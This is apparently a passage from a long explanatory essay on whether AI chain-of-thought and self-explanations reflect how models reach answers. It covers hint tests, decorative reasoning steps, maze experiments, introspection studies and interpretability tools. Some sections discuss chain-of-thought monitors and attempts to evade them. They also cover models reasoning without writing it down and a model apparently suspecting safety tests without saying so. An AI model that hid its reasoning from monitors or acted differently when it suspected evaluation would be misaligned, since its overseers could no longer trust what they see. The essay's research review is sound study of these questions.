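The exact percentages are uncertain. When two people relabelled a random sample, they blamed the inserted mistake for 24% of the hard reasoning results, where the study's own labels gave 44%. Their figures for academic knowledge and school mathematics were 15% and zero, so the order stayed the same. DeepSeek's model, which learned from a larger reasoning model, followed mistakes much less often and didn't show the same steady rise. It may be better at catching errors, and if so, its unchanged answers don't show that it didn't use the chain. All three models are very small by current standards.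 A leading model would easily answer most of these questions, so if the pattern holds for such models, their chains should matter most on much harder problems.

### Checking the model against its own rule

A stated reason usually implies something about how the model would answer in other cases. Suppose a model explains that the haze in Knoxville is Canadian smoke because the wind has been blowing from Canada. A researcher can ask the same question but say that the wind has been blowing from the Gulf of Mexico all week. If the model is just as confident that the smoke is Canadian, the wind probably wasn't one of its reasons.

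Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) set out a general version of this test in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They compare a model's description of its own behaviour with what it does on a range of cases, and propose training models so that the two agree. They score a simple pair of answers 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The same test applies to the professor hint, because two questions that differ only in somebody's stated opinion should usually get the same answer. Each answer may look sensible by itself, so finding the inconsistency requires comparing them.

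This test doesn't require access to the chain of thought, so people can use it on models whose makers hide the chain. The woman in Knoxville could try it in a few minutes. But a model can pass without having used the rule it stated, if the researcher tests only cases where that rule and the one it used give the same answer. Suppose a nurse says she judges fevers by the thermometer but actually goes by how flushed the patient looks. Her decisions will fit her stated rule as long as hot patients look flushed. To catch her, someone would have to find a patient who is flushed but has a normal temperature.

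### Answers that the model settles early

Cutting the chain at different points can also show when a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes cutting the chain after each step and making the model answer at once, to find the step after which the answer stays the same. For a chain of *n* steps this takes up to *n* + 1 runs, which is too much computation for everyday use, so the researchers also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the result from the model's internal activity.

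Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Reasoning Theater* to show that models sometimes keep writing after they are strongly confident in an answer, without revealing that confidence in the text. They call this performative reasoning. Ye and colleagues, cited by Young, found that a chain of thought has less influence on the answer after about 70% to 85% of its length.

The later steps in such a chain misrepresent the model's state if they read like a search for an answer it has already found. They might still be useful as checks, even when they don't change the answer, provided the model would have changed it if they had revealed an error.

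Probes can sometimes predict the final answer before the model has written any of its chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in ordinary models, researchers could also change the final answer by adjusting the internal activity that predicted it. But in GPT-OSS 20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, prediction was considerably worse on every set of questions but one, and the adjustments changed almost no answers. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model works out its answer mostly in the chain, possibly because training favors chains that help it do so.

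Being able to predict an answer doesn't show that the model has already reached it. A teacher may be almost certain that her best student will correctly find the longest side of a right triangle, but the student still has to do the calculation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested a very small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the model was likely from the first step to reach the right answer in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with it off. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. It would be safer to say that success was already likely, because the model might still have needed the steps.

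### Steps that matter and steps that look important

Even when the chain as a whole affects the answer, many of its steps may not. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) concludes that steps that influence the answer are often mixed with "decorative" steps that have very little effect on it. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect when open-source reasoning models answered mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced the models' performance.

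Du and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step changed the odds of the model reaching its original final answer. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached that answer. In one geometry problem, two steps that sound almost the same had different effects. The model wondered whether it had set the problem up wrongly, which made no difference. Later it wondered whether it had given one point the wrong coordinates, which uncovered an error and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

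By this measure, only about 2% of steps mattered, meaning they probably changed the odds by more than 10 percentage points. The other 98% may still be necessary. If a model would almost always write some version of a routine calculation at a certain point, writing it won't change the odds, even though the model would fail without it. Du and colleagues make this point and distinguish their measure from a test of whether a step was necessary.

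They then asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading the chain. The best model did better than chance but got only about a ninth of the score that the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training models for the task helped mostly with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. In wrong answers, the important step was often the last one, where the model stated a false conclusion that was easy to spot.

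The judges were language models and the chains came from small Qwen3 models, so a person reading a chain from a leading model might do better. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that a reader can tell what an answer depended on by noticing which steps are most important to the argument. The model may have been certain to write such a step anyway, and the step that kept the answer from being wrong may look like an aside.

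Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They gave a small reasoning model 100 descriptions of everyday conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. The share of its chains with at least one important step was 58% without a hint and 15% with a hint that favoured one answer. A chain can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the hint, even though none of its steps changes the likely answer.

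### When the model needs the chain

A model can use most of the planted hints, such as "the professor thinks it's C", without working anything out, so their influence may never need to appear in the text. This limits what the experiments can show. A commenter on the LessWrong page for Chen and colleagues' paper objects that the results are weak evidence about problems too hard to solve without writing down the steps. On those problems, the model probably does need to write out its long plan or calculation.

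METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. Some clues were simple enough to use at once, but others required the model to reason in writing. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model was using it, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*.

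METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can help developers notice dangerous behaviour even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer, and that people therefore draw the wrong lesson from failed hint tests. METR suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of itself.

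Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined three settings in 2025 and similarly found that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete its task, according to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger Nostalgebraist had already complained that people were turning the true claim that chains don't always reflect how a model solved a problem into a general distrust of chains.

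These results fit well with Jia and Mu's, despite very different methods. A model can't easily hide a calculation that it can only do in writing. But METR tested whether a monitor could catch a model using a clue, which is easier than establishing all the grounds for an answer. A chain might show that the model used a clue without showing why the model treated it as reliable.

The woman in Knoxville may also have asked a question too easy for the written reasoning to matter. A current model can probably answer "Canadian wildfires" without writing out any steps, so the steps it wrote could easily have had no effect on the answer. She would have better reason to think they mattered if she had asked the model to use twelve hours of wind readings to estimate when the smoke would arrive.

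### Is a chain of thought an explanation of the model?

Barez and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, which means understanding how a model reaches its outputs. They were responding to the common practice of treating chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this, including 16 of the 42 medical papers in the sample.

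They call a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, it discloses all the relevant causes of the answer, and the answer depends on its content. This definition is stricter than requiring the chain to report correctly what produced the answer. Under it, a model that reached its answer by a bad argument and reported that argument accurately would count as unfaithful. Whether the steps are sound is better treated as a separate question.

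Barez and colleagues' requirement of dependence also has a problem. They say a statement in the chain is irrelevant if someone can replace it with its opposite without changing the answer. But people often have more than one good reason for a belief. A woman who smells smoke and sees a high reading on an air monitor would still believe there was smoke if she lacked either piece of evidence, yet both are among her reasons. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that networks often have several routes to the same answer, and that when researchers block one, another can take over. The answer may therefore stay the same because the model had another route to it.

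They argue more broadly that a network does many things at once, while a chain of thought presents one step after another. When a model works out 24 ÷ 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and do the division, and a single line of reasoning leaves most of that out. This is a good reason to expect the written account to be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the account is false. A driver who says she stopped because the light was red leaves out what happened in her eyes and brain, but she has still explained why she stopped.

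Barez and colleagues are right that a chain isn't sufficient to explain a model without further checks. The hint tests alone establish that, since a reader can't see what a chain omits. But the evidence is against the stronger claim, which their title may suggest, that chains never explain anything about a model. Chains that omit a hint can still influence the answer, and on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, the chain helps the model reach the answer. The paper allows for this and discusses the view that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. That view fits the later experiments better than the title does.

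Unfaithfulness directly damages only one of the three uses of an explanation, reporting the model's own reasons. If the woman wants to know why her app said "Canadian smoke", an unfaithful explanation gives her a wrong or incomplete answer, and she may not notice. If she checks the argument herself, unfaithfulness doesn't make the argument any worse. It weakens the explanation as a sign of reliability only if she trusted the app because it seemed to have worked through the steps.

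## Are the written steps sound when the answer is right?

An explanation can be sound or faithful without being both. Suppose a model correctly simplifies 16/64 to 1/4. It might have divided the top and bottom by 16, crossed out the two sixes (an invalid method that happens to work here), or recalled the answer.

| | Sound steps | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | It divides by 16 and writes that it did. | It crosses out the sixes and writes that it did. |
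| **Unfaithful** | It recalls the answer and writes that it divided by 16. | It recalls the answer and writes that it crossed out the sixes. |

Crossing out matching digits gives the right answer in all four cases, but a pupil who learned this method would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness and the validity of steps separately, because a model's accuracy measures neither.

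### Mazes in which a program can check every step

Checking steps written in ordinary language is slow, and experts often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided these problems by training small models to solve mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments.

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid, and the answer is a path from start to goal. The standard algorithm A* finds such a path by keeping a list of cells it could visit next. It gives each cell a score, *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A cell three moves from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* always visits the cell with the lowest score next. The researchers logged a line each time A*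 listed or visited a cell, and used these lines as the chain of thought.

Researchers trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the steps of an A* search and the resulting path. They also wrote a program that replays the steps a model writes for a new maze. The program rejects the whole chain if any step is malformed, enters a wall or visits a cell that isn't on the search's list of cells to explore, or if the steps lead to a different path from the one the model gives.

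One model learned to solve grids with randomly placed walls from training chains that were all correct. It solved 56.2% of new grids of the same kind, but only 81.1% of its right answers came with fully valid steps. In a related experiment on mazes harder than any in training, the share of right answers with valid steps fell to 51.8%.

This standard is strict, because a chain may be hundreds of lines long and a single wrong line makes it count as invalid. If one line in 2,000 were wrong, about 18% of 400-line chains would contain an error. The second model may therefore have followed A* closely most of the time. Even so, nobody could infer from a correct path that the chain was free of errors.

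The researchers then corrupted the training data by pairing each maze with the A* lines from a different maze. Finally, they trained the models further, rewarding correct paths regardless of the steps, much as developers do with reasoning models.

| Mazes and training steps | Right answers | Of these, steps valid | Right answers after reward training | Of these, steps valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
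| No loops, correct steps | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped steps | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct steps | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped steps | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without steps, solved only 10%. Steps about the wrong maze therefore helped a lot, and on the random-wall grids they helped far more than correct steps did. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for steps to be consistent than correct. When they swapped only some of the steps, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more.

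After reward training, the steps stayed almost entirely valid on loop-free mazes. On random-wall grids, the model solved many more mazes, but the number it solved with valid steps fell from about 456 in 1,000 to 387. The reward depended only on the final path, so training did not favor correct steps.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) conclude that people shouldn't read such text as reasoning or thinking, because this gives them false confidence in the answers. The maze paper makes a more cautious claim, that the text can have a meaning people can follow but doesn't have to.

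The cautious version fits the evidence better, including an experiment in the maze paper's appendix. The group trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model about 20 times larger, on A* steps written in English. On three kinds of loop-free maze, it solved more than 99%, and the steps behind every right answer were valid. Training on swapped steps did no better than training on answers alone. On one kind of maze that wasn't in the training data, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct steps and 76.6% after training on swapped ones, so the content of the steps clearly mattered. But on cave-like mazes with loops, also absent from the training data, only 33.7% of its right answers had valid steps.

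### Good results with bad explanations, and the reverse

In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, the model's choices succeeded more often than its explanations (72% against 41%). A second experiment showed the opposite pattern. The model tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a neural network trains, for a small network that classifies images. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one round it correctly worked out that a new training method had made the training unstable, and it chose a common remedy, limiting the size of each adjustment. The network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

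The gaps are 31 percentage points in one direction and 30 in the other. If 72% of choices succeeded and 41% of explanations were right, at least 31% of choices must have succeeded with a wrong explanation. The model was often wrong about why a compiler change would work. With the network, it usually identified the problem correctly, but its remedy didn't follow from the diagnosis.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between the two gaps runs from 33.1 to 91.3. The second experiment had only ten rounds, so 60% and 90% are six and nine rounds. Chacón Sartori thinks the pattern depends on how much the model can observe, since it had direct access to the network's errors but only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of options, so two tasks aren't enough to establish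 the cause.

### Do leading models write sounder steps?

The maze models were tiny and trained only on mazes, so we may learn little from them about the models people use. General-purpose models seem to write sounder steps as they improve. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. But we can't dismiss Chacón Sartori's results on these grounds, because they came mainly from Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time.

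Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was more dismissive, telling Quanta Magazine that he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" for some of the previous summer's papers on AI reasoning. He called Apple's finding that reasoning models collapsed on fairly simple problems "wrong", blaming a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He didn't mention the maze experiments by name. His objection concerns whether models can solve such problems, and newer models have certainly solved much harder ones, but checking whether their written steps are sound still requires reading them.

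*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined the numbered solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote for 79 hard physics questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
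| No false step found | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

The zero is expected, since a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The 24 is more informative, because it means that about 16% of right answers came with a false step. Most of these errors mattered little. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion.

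The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one, the question was, in effect, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the *amplitude* goes down.

These results are much better than those for small models, but they have limits. The human and AI reviews agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Reviewers counted false claims but not missing justifications, so a solution with no false steps could still have gaps in its reasoning. The models also wrote these solutions for a reader, and their hidden chains of thought may be messier.

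In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted solutions in which a model used guessing, search or recall to get past the step that a question was meant to test. These shortcuts appeared in 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the rate was lower in physics (26.9%) than in mathematics (41.3%) or chemistry (39.4%). Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Opus 4.7.

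A shortcut can still be sound. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer is correct, even if an examiner might deduct marks for the method.

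### What a right answer says about the steps

How much a right answer says about the steps depends on how easily bad steps could have led to it. Let *s* be the share of a model's chains that are sound, and *g* the chance that an unsound chain still ends in the right answer. Since sound chains always end in right answers, the share of right answers that have sound chains is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

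Suppose half the chains are sound. On a question with four options, an unsound chain might still reach the right answer a quarter of the time, so 80% of right answers would have sound chains. If the answer is a number that unsound chains reach only once in a hundred attempts, the share rises to 99%.

In Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions, 24 of the 107 flawed solutions reached the right answer, so *g* was about 22%. In *GRACE* (2026), where models reason about a supplied text, 49.5% of chains that departed from the text at some point still reached the right answer. One reason is that a model can ignore the text and use an answer it learned in training.

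In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physics, with answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programs it wrote, got 49 right. It probably did most of the physics correctly, since errors would rarely lead to the right number by chance. But Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, and much of the working may have been in Astra's programs rather than in any explanation.

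The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers proved right once those errors were corrected. In these cases, it would have been a mistake to reject the model's reasoning because an expert had a different answer.

Such mistakes are common in tests of AI. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 cases from three physics tests in which a model's answers had been marked wrong. They traced 148 to faults in the test or its grading. One grading program rejected *P*/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6*P*/18. An answer key can also make bad reasoning look good, because a model that made the same mistake as the key would get full marks. Yeadon and colleagues found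 defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

Knowing the supposed answer can also make a checker worse at reading the steps. Yeadon and colleagues asked AI models to look for errors in the solutions. When the researchers falsely told seven of these models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models reported errors far less often than when they were given no answer. They even passed 55% of the solutions in which they had previously identified the exact step that went wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) similarly reports that models grading mathematics may miss an invalid step when the final answer is right. Anyone judging whether an argument is sound would do better to check it before looking up the answer.

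### What sound-looking steps say about the answer

A reader can usually see the steps but doesn't know whether the answer is right. If the steps are sound, the answer must be true. But she knows only that they look sound to her, and how strongly that supports the answer depends on how good she is at finding errors.

AI checkers can differ greatly in how well their approval predicts a right answer. Of the 237 physics solutions, 65% had right answers. Yeadon and colleagues' published error rates imply that when Claude Fable 5 found nothing wrong with a solution, the answer was right about 91% of the time. When Qwen-2.5-72B, a much weaker model, found nothing wrong, the figure was about 68%, barely above the 65% for all the solutions.

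How well a reader can judge the steps also depends on the task. In school algebra, the question supplies the premises and every step is on the page, so a competent reader can be nearly certain of the answer. Research physics is harder to judge because a step can be correct in itself but not apply to the problem. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, found that models often complete individual derivations without solving the whole problem, sometimes because they apply a calculation outside the conditions in which the theory holds. A reader who checks only that each line follows from the last will miss that kind of error.

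With practical advice, even a correct diagnosis may be little evidence that the remedy will work, as in Chacón Sartori's second experiment. With a question about today's haze, the reader can't check the facts behind the steps just by reading them. The woman in Knoxville can see that the model's four steps make a good case if they are true, but they would look just as good on a day without fires.

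## Can a model report its reasons when asked afterwards?

If the four steps leave the woman in Knoxville unsure, she can ask the app why it said the haze was smoke. A friend who had looked at a fire map would probably mention it. The app will also reply, but it writes the reply by repeatedly picking a likely next token, as it does with everything it writes. The model can report what produced its first answer only if it still has some information about that process and uses it.

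### What is left of the first answer

A model does keep some of this information. For every token it reads or writes, each layer produces a pattern of internal activity, a long list of numbers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. So when a model explains itself later in the same conversation, it can use both its earlier words and the activity behind them. If the app has discarded that activity to save memory, the model recomputes it from the text.

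Other information is lost. If the app drops the chain of thought after each answer, as OpenAI's models did by default before GPT-5.6, the model has neither that text nor the activity that went with it. The program also usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities. If "smoke" had a probability of 60% and "humidity" 40%, the app said "smoke" partly by chance, but its later input contains only the chosen word. Some information survives but is hard to use. Activity passes through the layers in order, so when the network writes the explanation, a result it reached in its last few layers is available only to those layers, which leaves little processing to turn the result into words.

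If a user pasted the conversation into a different model and asked why the first model gave its answer, the explanation would probably be just as plausible, even though the second model had no part in producing the answer. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model used any information about its own earlier processing.

### Carrying the one

The best-known example of a mismatch comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

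When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This correctly explains how to add, but it is mostly wrong as a report of what the model did. Both methods do involve finding the last digit.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such help. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and nothing in training made its explanations match its method. The same could be true of many other tasks that models do well and explain in human terms.

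The example shows that a model's later account can be wrong, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Even in those cases, it captured a small fraction of what the network was doing.

### Do models know anything about themselves?

Felix Binder and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that doesn't require looking inside the network. They defined introspection as gaining knowledge from one's internal states rather than from training data. A model with this ability should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model was trained on examples of that behaviour.

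"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) asked models questions such as what the second letter of their reply to a certain prompt would be. It trained one model to predict itself and a second model to predict the first, using the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly about half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only about a third of the time. So Llama seems to have used something about itself that its past behaviour didn't reveal. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks, such as those involving longer replies.

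A model might also predict its answer without knowing the reasons for it, just as someone can know that he would panic on a cliff edge without knowing why. To report the answer's second letter, for example, the model might work out what it would write and then pick out that letter.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models know their reasons. Researchers trained models to choose between things like flats according to randomly generated preferences. One model might learn to give natural light three times as much weight as quiet. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, and compared the replies with the weights that best fitted the models' choices. Because the preferences were random, a model couldn't get them right by guessing what most buyers want. The models reported their weights fairly accurately. Training them to report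 more accurately also improved their reports about choices that the researchers hadn't trained them to make.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used a similar task to track this ability as it developed in Qwen3 models. At one point in training, the weights revealed by a model's choices had a correlation of 0.92 with the weights it was supposed to learn. The weights it reported had a correlation of 0.83 with the revealed weights, although it had not been trained to report them. Accurate reports emerged much later in training than the choices, so a model can apply a rule long before it can state it.

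A model could report its reasons accurately without introspection, just as a man who has read his medical notes can report that his blood pressure is high without feeling it. The researchers therefore looked inside the models to see whether the reports and the choices had a common cause, and found several lines of evidence that they did. This is the best evidence so far that a model's account of its reasons can depend on those reasons. But these models had been trained extensively on one narrow kind of decision, and models don't get such training for most questions people ask.

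In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a concept planted in its internal activity. He recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it could detect one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported a planted thought when there wasn't one. It sometimes named the concept before the concept had affected any of its text, so it couldn't have detected the concept by reading its own output.

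Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it said something. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. So the model used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own, even when it invented the explanation.

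Models may be able to report some kinds of processing and not others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but don't notice their brains adjusting their posture. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which a model seemed to use the fact that a text was in Spanish in two separate ways. It used the fact automatically to process the language, and it could also report the fact and reason about it deliberately. The researchers' intervention disrupted only the reporting and deliberate reasoning. Claude's way of adding may also be automatic, which would explain why Claude described the method taught in school when asked how it added.

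### Do explanations name what changed the answer?

Most users want to know why the model gave one particular answer. Researchers can test such explanations by adding a single word to the question, which is a variant of the hint test. If "this morning" becomes "this humid morning" and the answer changes from "smoke" to "humidity", the explanation should mention that the morning was humid.

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into three sets of questions, 20,000 times for each set, and tested 62 models. An older version of the test counted how often explanations mentioned the inserted word when it had changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues instead measured the correlation between whether the word changed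 the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

| | Mentions the word when it changed the answer | Mentions the word when it didn't | Older score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Long explanations | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90% | 0 |

The long explanations do better on the older test but don't help a reader tell which words mattered.

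Larger models' explanations were consistently more faithful by these measures. But training models to follow instructions gave them no clear advantage over models that imitated human explanations, and the differences were often due to the explanations' length. The test included explanations written before the answer as well as after it. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. A larger model may also be better at guessing which words probably matter. An outsider could make the same guess from the question alone, so this test can't establish that a model has any special knowledge of itself.

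In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied a different kind of influence, documents that contradict what a model learned in training. Earlier work had found that models tend to follow such documents about obscure facts and resist them about famous ones. A faithful explanation might therefore be, "I know little about this person, so I went with the document."

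Jeripity Venkata gave eight models 200 factual questions with documents containing false answers. Some prompts presented the document as a source the user had found, while others told the model to rely on its own knowledge. On obscure questions, the same model gave opposite answers to the two prompts in 71 cases, but its reasoning hardly changed. Explanations for opposite answers were almost as similar in meaning (0.784) as explanations for the same answer (0.817), and far more similar than explanations about unrelated questions (0.140). In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician, as the document claimed. In both replies it described him as a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a famous comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim in one and rejected it in the other.

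The models wrote this reasoning before their final answers, so the study isn't strictly about later explanations. The method also makes the reasoning look less informative than it was. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are the very words a model would use to report which source it relied on. The facts about Seki are the same whichever source the model trusts, which helps explain why the remaining text was similar.

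The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure questions, these ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was 0.134, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Jeripity Venkata concludes that people monitoring models should read expressions of confidence and not the argument, but they would learn very little about any single answer by doing so.

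### Reading the reasons from inside

Researchers could avoid relying on the model's account by reading its reasons directly from its internal activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) explains that they would need to identify both the claim a model is representing and whether the model is treating it as true, as a goal or as a supposition. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "smoke" and "Canada" are both active in the app's network, the model may be representing that the smoke came from Canada or that it didn't. Philosophers call states like believing or wanting that something is so "propositional attitudes". Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He allows for looser versions of belief and desire, which even a thermostat might have, so the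 project doesn't depend on settling whether models have minds.

A list of attitudes still wouldn't show which of them led to which. A thought log for the neighbour who blames Canada for everything would record that he believed the four facts in the newspaper and that he believed the haze was Canadian smoke, but not that the first beliefs played no part in forming the second. To find a model's reasons, researchers also have to establish which states produced the answer, usually by changing one and seeing what happens to the answer.

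Researchers have tested how models reach their answers in simple cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had said that it first worked out which state Dallas was in, this experiment would have supported its explanation.

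*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt pattern as close as possible to the original. Pairs of models trained this way scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average pattern and 1 is a perfect match.

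The translation is also generated text, so it could be as plausible and as wrong as the model's own account. Unlike an ordinary explanation, it is checked by a second model, which can't rebuild the pattern from a description that leaves out too much. But the translation can still contain invented details. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, the translation may name a particular king who never appears in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur and test them in other ways. When a translation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, converted the edited text back into activity and put that into the model. The model produced the new rhyme only about half the time.

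The method has also helped explain unplanned behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a question in English. The translations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

Translations can also pick up things that a model doesn't mention. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that translations suggested Opus 4.6 suspected a test more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 safety evaluations. On seven of those, the model never said so. The rate in ordinary use, where there was no test to suspect, was 4%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself.

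*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's team had turned away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult. Translating the networks' activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, but not reliably enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

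Such tools are increasingly needed because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Researchers have these tools, but the woman in Knoxville cannot look inside her app's network, so for now she can only ask the app for its reasons.

### People invent reasons too

Altman argued at Davos that this leaves her no worse off than she is with other people, whose brains she can't inspect either. Psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong.

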